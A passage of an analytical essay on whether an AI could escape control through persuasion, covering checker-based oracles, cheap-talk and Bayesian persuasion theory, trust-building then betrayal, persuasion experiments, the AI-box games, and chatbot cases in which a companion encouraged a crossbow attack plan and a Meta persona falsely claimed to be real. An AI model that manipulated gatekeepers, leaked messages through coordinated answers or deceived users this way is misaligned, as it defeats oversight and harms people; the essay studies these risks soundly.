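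However, usefulness and risk can rise at different rates. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a system in which an AI sends a proof to a simple checking program. The program reports only whether the proof is correct, then deletes it. People can trust a "yes" without trusting the AI, as long as the checker works. The proposal extends to every problem in NP, the class of yes/no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. A "no" is much less informative, because the AI may have failed to find a proof or withheld one.

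The checker greatly reduces the danger of a biased answer, but it also removes most of what people usually want. An engineer who learns that a bridge design meeting her specifications exists still does not have the design. The answer to the merger question is valuable to the board, but no program can check it. So the trade-off depends on both the length of an answer and whether people can verify it, and many of the decisions that give an adviser influence are hard to verify.

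### Many answers over time

The engineer could get her design by asking more questions. She could ask whether a valid design exists whose description begins with 1, then, if the answer is yes, whether one exists that begins with 11, and so on. If the AI answers each question, she can recover the whole file one bit at a time. At a thousand questions a day, a 160-million-bit design would take about 438 years. A program that asked a million a day would need 160 days.

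The purchasing clerk's 26 bits a day come to about 6,500 bits in a working year, roughly a page or two of compressed text. This total matters for safety only if the AI can coordinate its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that their oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that also maximized later rewards could give a series of answers that are each harmless but add up to something dangerous.

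Separate oracles could cause the same problem. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two oracles could each supply part of a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring each answer fully before asking the next question. That is easy when the question is about next week's share prices, but someone who asked which supplier would be most reliable over the next three years would have to wait three years before asking anything else.

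## What an adviser can get a rational listener to do

A carmaker's directors can ignore an AI adviser's recommendation to merge with another company if they suspect that the adviser has its own reasons for wanting the merger. Whether they should ignore it depends on how far the adviser's interests differ from theirs. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information advice can convey when the listener knows about this difference and allows for it.

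### Cheap talk

In their model, a sender has information that a receiver needs. He sends her a message, and she makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such a message *cheap talk* when it takes no money or effort to send, binds nobody and matters only for the information it conveys. Lying carries no penalty, so the receiver has to work out what the sender would gain by it.

Suppose the purchasing clerk must order a year's supply of paper, and only the AI knows how many boxes the company will need. Any number from 0 to 1,500 is equally likely. The clerk wants to order exactly the right number, but the AI wants her to order 75 boxes more than that, and she knows this. If she believed its figures, it would add 75 to each. If she subtracted 75 to compensate, it would add 150. A precise figure from the AI therefore can't be credible.

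The clerk can believe a vague answer. Suppose the AI reports only whether the company needs fewer than 200 boxes, 200 to 700, or more than 700, and the clerk orders the middle of the range: 100, 450 or 1,100. If the company needs 600, the AI's target is an order of 675. The honest answer leads her to order 450, while "more than 700" would lead her to order 1,100, which is further from 675. Whatever the company needs, the AI never gains by naming the wrong range.

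In this example, each range has to be 300 boxes (four times the AI's bias) longer than the one below it. A larger bias leaves room for fewer ranges. If the AI aims for 375 or more extra boxes, only one range is left, from 0 to 1,500, so the clerk learns nothing and orders 750 whatever the AI writes. Economists call this *babbling*. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, all advice of this kind takes the form of ranges, and that it can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

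Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, points out that messages can be uninformative ("babbling") even between people with identical interests, because nobody has a reason to listen to a speaker they expect to be uninformative. He also describes a laboratory experiment by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, who found some support for the prediction that messages become less informative as the conflict of interest grows. In another experiment, Valley and colleagues let buyers and sellers talk, and the traders often revealed so much private information that they exceeded a theoretical limit on deals between self-interested parties. Real people may therefore gain more from cheap talk than the theory allows, and also trust it more than they should.

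The theory gives sceptics a good reply to the scenario in which an AI uses a text terminal to persuade its gatekeeper to release it. If the gatekeeper is sure that the AI would ask for its release whatever the facts were, she learns nothing from the request. To persuade her, the AI needs evidence that she can check.

### Bayesian persuasion

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a speaker with such evidence can influence a fully rational listener who knows the speaker chose it to serve his own ends. "Bayesian" means that the listener updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

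In the main example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows what kind of investigation he chose.

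If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, because a 30% chance of guilt is below her 50% threshold. If he settles every case beyond doubt, she convicts 30% of defendants. He wins the most convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which meets her threshold, so she convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

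Nobody has deceived the judge, but she is right about 70 defendants in 100, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who does something similar by frankly telling some buyers that a car is wrong for them, which makes the remaining customers more willing to buy.

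He cannot get more than 60 convictions, and the reason applies to any request. Let *p* be the listener's prior, the probability she gives at the start that doing what the speaker wants is right. Let *q* be the confidence she needs before she acts, and *P* the probability that she ends up acting. Evidence can raise her belief on some occasions and lower it on others, but her belief after the evidence must average out to *p*. Otherwise she could predict which way she was about to change her mind and should have changed it already. When she acts, her belief is at least *q*, and when she doesn't, it is at least zero. So

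*p* ≥ *P* × *q*, and therefore *P* ≤ *p*/*q*.

For the judge, the ceiling is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication, including cheap talk, gives the speaker a larger gain. The formula doesn't include the speaker's intelligence, so a cleverer adviser cannot raise the ceiling by finding better words, though it may come closer to it than a clumsy one.

The result covers only persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude payments and anything else that changes what the listener stands to gain, much as Yudkowsky's rules for his release game excluded real bribes. An AI that offers to finish the clerk's quarterly report in exchange for a password is trading with her, so the bound does not apply.

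### One listener and a hundred

Suppose the AI asks the clerk to connect it to the company's payment system. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the request is justified and wants to be 90% sure before she agrees. She will then agree at most 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1%, of the time.

Most of that 1.1% is harmless. Out of 10,000 such requests, she expects 100 to be justified, and she can agree to at most 111. If she agrees to all 100 justified requests, she can agree to only 11 of the other 9,900, or about one in 900. An AI whose requests were never justified would therefore succeed with her at most about 0.1% of the time.

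If the AI makes separate requests to 100 people like her, the cases are independent, and one agreement is enough, the bound on the chance of getting at least one rises to 1 − (1 − 0.0111)¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. An adviser that succeeded only when its request was justified would already reach 63%, which is the chance that at least one of the 100 requests is justified. The chance that somebody agrees to an unjustified request is about 10%. If all 100 people are judging the same request, so that it is justified for all or none of them, the bound on at least one agreement is only about 12%.

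Ten percent is still a hundred times the risk from one clerk, and with 1,000 separate requests the chance that an unjustified one gets through reaches about 67%. A system that talks to a billion people could make far more attempts, although few of those people control anything it could use. If every approver must agree, adding approvers lowers the risk, because the system has to persuade even the least persuadable of them.

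When the AI needs only one listener to agree, the most persuadable one matters most. If one of the hundred gives such requests a 20% chance of being justified and needs to be only 60% sure before agreeing, she may agree to one unjustified request in six, which is a greater risk than the other 99 pose together. The listeners' decisions may also not be independent. Colleagues who talk to each other will find out that the AI has asked all of them, and a sensible listener who learns that 99 others have refused will become more suspicious.

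### An adviser that people consult about everything

The bound holds only if the listener knows how the speaker selects what to say, updates correctly on what she hears, and has beliefs that did not come from the speaker.

To see why the speaker's selection matters, suppose the prosecutor uses a forensic test that incriminates every guilty defendant and mistakenly incriminates 10% of innocent ones. The judge believes he runs it once, so an incriminating result raises her estimate of guilt from 30% to 81%, and she convicts. In fact, he runs the test up to ten times and, if any result is incriminating, reports only that one. If the errors are independent, about 65% of innocent defendants will get at least one incriminating result, and the judge will convict 76 defendants in 100, well above the supposed maximum of 60. If she had known about the repeated tests, the same result would have raised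 her estimate only to about 40%, and she would have acquitted.

Someone who consults an AI is closer to the uninformed judge. She doesn't see the other answers the system could have given, and she has little idea which kinds of answer its training favoured. She may also not know whether it has an aim of its own or how strong that aim is, whereas the clerk in the cheap-talk example knew the AI's bias exactly.

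Listeners can update incorrectly whoever is speaking. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that, in a simple model, a lobbyist facing a rational politician should either pay for a fully revealing study or pay for none. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, though lobbyists may instead be unable to commit to leaving the results alone, or the model may have their interests wrong. People can also give good evidence too little weight, which leaves a persuader below the ceiling for a rational listener. Experiments on AI persuasion measure how much real people change their minds.

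The requirement that a listener's beliefs come from sources other than the AI is hardest to meet when people consult the AI about everything. The clerk's 1% comes from her general picture of computers, her company and the risks of fraud. If she formed much of that picture by talking to the same AI, its earlier answers may have raised the 1% long before any request arrives. The AI could also influence her 90% threshold. That threshold makes sense if wrongly agreeing would be nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, and she may have asked the AI how bad a mistake would be.

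The table below shows how much this matters. The last column is the better guide to risk because it does not depend on how often requests are really justified.

| Her prior | Confidence she needs | Most requests she expects to grant | Most unjustified requests she would grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 5% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |

An adviser that can shift both numbers can move the clerk from the top row to the bottom row, which is the judge's position. The share of unjustified requests she might grant then rises nearly 400-fold, even though she reasons correctly from her beliefs at each step.

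A perfect reasoner would not be caught this way. She would treat months of conversation as one message from an interested party, and the original bound would apply to all of it, starting from what she believed before the first conversation. But people rarely remember where they learned a fact, and someone who has used such a system since childhood may have no earlier beliefs to go back to.

Sceptics can point out that the prosecutor's best strategy leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting when she convicts. Even a little more information would then be worth having, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note. A listener who consults one independent expert before agreeing to anything important can undo much of an adviser's work, but an expert who puts the question to the same AI adds little.

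### Formal and real authority

An adviser can gain control of decisions without persuading anyone of anything false. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a subordinate who knows more than a superior can have real authority over decisions while the superior keeps formal authority. For example, a shipping heir who knows less about the business than his secretary may sign whatever the secretary drafts.

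In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. At least one would be very bad for the boss, so she won't pick at random. She learns the facts with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she knows the facts, she chooses her own favourite. If only he knows them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because rejecting it would leave her with no project or a blind guess. He controls the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

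Suppose a finance director handles 10 purchasing decisions a week, has time to investigate 8 of them, and has an AI that finds its preferred option 90% of the time. The AI then has real authority over 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the decisions. If the company grows and she handles 100 decisions a week but can still investigate only 8, the AI's share rises to 0.92 × 0.9, or about 83%, even though her formal rights and the AI's behavior haven't changed.

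She may be right to accept this. If the AI's favourite option is worth on average 70% as much to her as her own favourite, her return per decision falls from 93% of the best possible to 66%. But she now makes ten times as many decisions, so her total return rises about sevenfold. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm in their model always does best by giving the boss more subordinates than she can properly supervise, partly because subordinates work harder to find good projects when she is less likely to overrule them.

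In this model, the director rationally checks the AI's work less as the AI becomes more capable, because checking gains her less. If her own favourite is worth *B* to her, the AI's favourite is worth a fraction *α* of that, and the AI finds its option with probability *e*, then learning the facts herself gains her (1 − *αe*) × *B*. With *α* at 0.7, the gain is 65% of *B* if the AI finds its option half the time and about 34% if it does so 95% of the time. Urgency has a similar effect, because investigating delays a profitable project. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human approval of AI decisions to decay into rubber-stamping, and under this model that could happen even among conscientious people.

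This supports the any-channel argument better than the persuasion models do, since it requires neither deception nor a listener who reasons badly. But the boss approves blindly only while the two sides' interests are reasonably close. If she came to think that a typical proposal would harm her, she would do better to reject any she had not examined. She can also reverse any decision she looks into, and Aghion and Tirole predict that she will keep control of matters she already understands well.

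The AI also controls only the kinds of decision that reach it. An AI with real authority over paper suppliers can favour one supplier over another, but it can't give itself a bank account unless somebody refers that decision to it too. Whether this influence spreads depends on how people decide what else to delegate, and they usually judge by how well the adviser has done so far.

### Trust built over time

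*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can show he is reliable only through his actions, so he becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. An adviser with bad motives has the same incentive to build credibility, until he gains more by exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in a study of how states manage secret sources of intelligence, summarise later research as finding that exploitation typically follows an early period of trust-building.

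A record of good advice is evidence of good intentions only to the extent that a hostile adviser would probably have given bad advice by now. Suppose the clerk starts with a 10% suspicion that the AI is hostile. If she thinks a hostile AI would give bad advice one time in five, ten good answers in a row should reduce her suspicion to about 1%. If she thinks a hostile AI would answer every small question honestly, the ten good answers are no evidence of its motives, and her suspicion should stay at 10%. A good record is much better evidence of competence, which people easily confuse with good intentions.

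Suppose each honest round is worth 1 unit to a hostile adviser, and after each round there is a 10% chance that the relationship ends for some outside reason. Staying honest is then worth 10 units on average. If a betrayal would end the relationship and bring in less than 10 units, the adviser does better to stay honest, and the clerk gets good advice for as long as the arrangement lasts. If she lets it decide something worth 50 units, it does better to betray her at once. Keeping each decision small compared with the value of future dealings therefore protects her, and a company that rewards a good record with ever larger decisions gradually removes that protection.

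People do give up some profit to protect their credibility. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which a leader with private information about returns advised followers on a joint investment that often benefited the leader more than them. Leaders held back advice that could have been profitable for them to keep their followers' trust.

Some differences between an AI service and Sobel's adviser make betrayal more attractive, and others make it less so. In Sobel's model, an adviser can exploit only the trust it has earned itself. When a company replaces one version of an AI with the next, users tend to transfer their trust to the new version before it has answered a single question. A version that expects to be replaced also has less future business to lose. If the chance of an ending were 50% per round instead of 10%, a betrayal worth only 2 units would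 be enough to tempt it. But millions of people use the same system, so if one of them exposes a betrayal, the rest may stop trusting it on the same day. That threat deters a hostile system only if people can recognise bad advice, and a board that makes two acquisitions a year may need a century to do so.

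## Experiments on how well AI persuades people

There are theoretical limits on what an adviser can achieve with a rational listener, but how much real people change their minds has to be measured. Researchers have done this with very large samples since 2025, and in 2026 one team tested AI systems against some of the most skilled human persuaders it could recruit.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly recorded their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in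 ratings with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

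| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points, such as a move from 40 to 53 on the scale. (The last row compares the coached debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, where the AI did slightly better.) The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten proposals. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

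### Holding the AI to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap. First, they gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed a participant's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

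The researchers then restricted the length and speed of the AI's replies. These had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the AI's replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The width of the channel therefore mattered, which supports keeping output channels narrow. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as coached champions. Cutting its words per message by four-fifths removed only about 30% of its effect (4.2 points out of roughly 13.8). The restricted channel was also much wider than that of an oracle that answers yes or no, carrying about 350 words in a typical conversation, or perhaps 2,000 bits after good compression.

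The experiment limited length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. A short message contains fewer arguments, and a slow one gives the reader time to think of objections. If delay alone reduced persuasion, an employer could make the purchasing clerk's AI less persuasive by delaying its messages a minute and a half, without cutting its advice to 55 words.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Restricting the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only slightly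 more than half as much.

This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The researchers never varied the number of claims on its own, and the coached debaters tied with the restricted AI while making far fewer claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which implies a total of about 4.6, compared with the AI's 12. The humans may have been slightly more persuasive per claim.

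Accuracy seems to have mattered less than quantity, since the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false. The ceiling on persuasion for a rational listener assumes that she understands how the speaker selects evidence, but these participants could hardly tell which evidence was wrong.

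### Training, size and conversation

An overlapping team had already studied why some AI systems persuade better than others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on ten political questions and found that GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral ones did. Training a small model on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on people's preferences between arguments added almost nothing.

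The any-channel argument depends on what happens as AI becomes more capable, and the evidence in the *Science* study is mixed. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. At that rate, raising the effect from 10 points to 50 through computing power alone would take 25 tenfold increases. But computing power is only one source of capability. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

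They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a participant most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Persuasiveness therefore depends partly on whether someone has trained the system for it, so a system that is brilliant at mathematics may be less persuasive than a much weaker one.

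Personal information helped surprisingly little, adding 0.43 points on average. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some were also trained on details such as age and party. The small gain is evidence against the idea that an AI could study the purchasing clerk and find words that would persuade her in particular, although it could learn much more about her from a year of daily conversations than from a short questionnaire.

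The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

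### From opinions to actions

An AI gains nothing by persuading someone unless that person acts as a result. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, in which 14,779 UK adults were asked to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in the other.

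The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight sets of instructions in the second. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05 in the first and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. With so few conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But other results support the same conclusion. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best of the eight for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points.

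The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions moved mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. This matters for the choice premise of the any-channel argument because a short conversation seems less able to turn opponents into helpers than to prompt people to do what they already favour. But a system that talks to many people will meet some who already favour what it proposes, and opinion surveys would be of little use in predicting what they might do.

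In the fourth experiment of the study with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%, a difference of 14.7 percentage points. The difference was 10.8 points in an earlier version of the paper, which Jack Clark summarised in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

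Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their policy proposals again. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

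An AI that needed lasting support would therefore have to keep talking to people, as an AI used as a daily adviser would do anyway. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. Fading also offers no protection when the AI needs someone to act only once. If the clerk gives away a password on Monday, regretting it by Friday helps little unless someone can still change the password in time.

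### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Small donations do not test this prediction, because many people give to charity without any persuasion, and giving away 20 pence of an unexpected bonus hardly harms the giver. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which an AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity.

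In a proper test, an AI would try to persuade people to accept a loss they would mind, and its results would be compared with those of trained human persuaders. Several studies come closer to this than the donation experiment in some respects, but each lacks such a loss, trained persuaders, or both.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to steer them. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time with an AI partner and 35.4% of the time with a human one, although the humans earned money for succeeding. Some participants would have chosen the wrong answer without any advice. Those who followed bad advice lost part of their reward, but not knowingly, because they thought the answer was right. The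 human persuaders were online workers with no special training. The AI's influence declined over the quiz as people learned that it was unreliable, while the humans' influence did not.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, finance or health, including a decision about real money. Gemini 3 Pro changed both beliefs and behaviour, though the size of the effect varied by topic and country. The comparison group read information cards, so the results cannot show whether a trained person would have been more persuasive than the model. The researchers also say that a decisive test is unlikely because it would be unethical to cause participants serious harm.

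Two other studies look more like exploitation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people chatted for seven days with a partner in a simulated online romance scam. They complied with a request 46% of the time when the partner was an AI and 18% of the time when it was a human operator. This suggests that an AI can build trust over several days, but agreeing to a request in a study risks much less than handing over one's savings. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an AI had up to ten rounds of conversation to try to get 100 dollars from participants, who knew the money was imaginary.

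So the prediction remains untested at the stakes that matter most, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve, yet champion debaters were several points below that limit at changing political opinions by text.

They could still answer that their prediction allows humans to use simple automated tools. A canvasser with a library of prepared answers could send long, factual messages almost as quickly as an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. If the AI led because it could send more text in the same time, prepared answers might remove much of its lead.

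### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky's role-plays were an early, informal test of whether a person will accept a loss after a conversation. Both players in his 2002 games gave up a small payment by releasing him. He later played three more games with people who offered thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped playing. His known record is three wins and two losses.

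The win for thousands of dollars is the most interesting result, because few people would give up that much as a favour to the other player, but one success in three games is a very small sample. The games also reproduced only part of the real situation. Both participants were human, and the gatekeeper knew it. He could end the game by typing that he was letting the AI out, and he would lose only the bet. A real gatekeeper would have to consider what the AI might do next, and probably also his colleagues, instructions and career.

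The missing transcripts make the wins hard to interpret. A player might have given in because he found an argument convincing, wanted other people to take the danger seriously, or had agreed to treat an imaginary world as real and followed its logic. Outsiders cannot tell which, and each explanation has different implications for a real laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues also withhold most of their transcripts, because they often contain personal data and could be used to train persuasive models. But they have published 24 examples, along with the data and code needed to check the results.

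The players were also volunteers who knew of Yudkowsky's argument, doubted it, and were willing to spend hours defending their view. Such people may be more stubborn than average, or more willing to be moved by a clever argument about AI. The games show that at least some people who were confident they would refuse gave in, but not how common such people are. Yudkowsky's two losses are weak evidence about a far more capable system.

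### Is superpersuasion possible?

Superpersuasion is a hypothetical ability to persuade people far better than the best human persuaders can. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the term when discussing the 2026 experiments and concluded that whoever controls such systems can change society. Whether the results count as superpersuasion depends on how large a gap "far" implies. The best individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points and the AI averaged 13.9, about 1.4 times as much. In the donation experiment, the AI's effect was about three times that of the canvassers, but the sums were tiny. Outperforming experts at these tasks is far short of being able to get any listener to do anything.

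If the AI's lead comes from the amount of information it supplies, reading speed limits how much larger that lead can get. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. An adult who reads 240 words a minute could read at most about 3,400 words in that time, even without replying. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points, so if the logarithmic pattern continued, doubling the number to 74 would add about 2.6 more. A much more persuasive system would therefore have to improve what it writes rather than only write more.

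Sceptics doubt that, for most requests, there are words that would persuade a listener to agree. They point out that superior intelligence cannot always make up for a lack of options. A superb chess player who starts with half the pieces may lose to a mediocre one. Much human influence also depends on things that text alone cannot provide. Employers pay salaries, friends offer company, and car dealers offer test drives. Charismatic leaders usually had a receptive public, an organisation and extensive publicity, so their success may be poor evidence of what one speaker can do in one conversation. A listener who has decided in advance to refuse can also end the conversation.

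People who take superpersuasion seriously reply that doubters fail to imagine what a sufficiently capable system could do, including how it could take a listener's resolve to refuse into account. Security researchers have recovered a secret encryption key by filming a device's power light, which most people would have called impossible. Human minds have had no comparable security testing, and fraudsters, cults and advertisers already find weaknesses in them with ordinary human intelligence.

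The comparison with computer security is suggestive but incomplete, because the researchers could buy the same device, study it for months and repeat an attack until it worked. An AI talking to the clerk has no copy of her to experiment on, learns about her mostly from what she types, and may lose her trust with its first serious mistake. It could practise on other people or on simulations, but how much this would help depends on how similar people are to one another. In the *Science* study, using personal information helped only slightly, which suggests that the same arguments work on many people, at least for political opinions. If so, practice would be more useful, but warning people about the arguments would also be easier.

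The version of the any-channel argument that relies on numbers does not depend on superpersuasion, since AIs of ordinary human skill could talk to millions of people at once. But they would need an audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard attention as a serious obstacle because they had to pay participants to take part in the conversations. They add that identity checks may keep AI systems from reaching many of the people they are meant to persuade. But telling readers that an AI wrote a message has not so far made the message less persuasive.

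A popular chatbot already has an audience, since people come to it for help. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations in which nobody needed persuading, about half of them with no instruction to persuade. Of the 7,657 uninstructed replies they analysed, all but three contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of human comments on the same topics on Reddit. They counted logical arguments as persuasion and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The finding is therefore more about the opportunity to persuade than about actual influence, but it suggests that a system in everyday use would not have to change its manner noticeably to persuade people.

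The averages in these experiments are also a poor guide to what a single gatekeeper would do. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, some participants followed the AI's advice on every question and others on only one in ten. An average shift of 13 points could occur whether nobody would give an AI a password or a few people would do so within minutes. An AI that needs only one helper would depend on those few people, and studies of average opinion are not designed to find them.

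## Chatbot conversations that led people to act

Averages don't show the few people who do something drastic after talking to a chatbot. Courts and reporters have documented some of these cases in detail, often including what else was going on in the person's life.

### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and two other offences, and received nine years' custody, beginning in a secure hospital. The facts are unusually well established because the judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days before setting out his findings in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

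Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, on 2 December and named his companion Sarai. He told it he was an assassin and that he believed his purpose was to kill the Queen. It replied "that's very wise" and said it thought he could do it, according to RTÉ's report of the court hearing. Three days before Christmas, he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him.

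But Chail had conceived the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow in November, both before he started using the app. Hilliard found that the idea also came before Chail's mental illness. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, the chatbot replied that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, and the judge accepted that he gave up because of it.

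Within one month, the same system encouraged the attack and supplied the thought that ended it, so it is hard to see a consistent goal in its behavior. A companion designed to be supportive will support whatever its user brings up, whether that is assassination or survival.

The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but they disagreed less about the chatbot's influence. The one treating him thought his lonely and suicidal state made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's expert, who doubted that he was psychotic, also thought the chatbot's supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

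### An invitation to New York

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, set out for New York to meet a chatbot. It was "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger, and his first message to it was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. He invited it to visit him, and the chatbot flirted and offered to come that weekend, but he suggested visiting it instead. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it assured him that it was and gave him a New York address and a door code. He left after dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and died three days later. Horwitz (2025) reported the case in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using transcripts that the family supplied.

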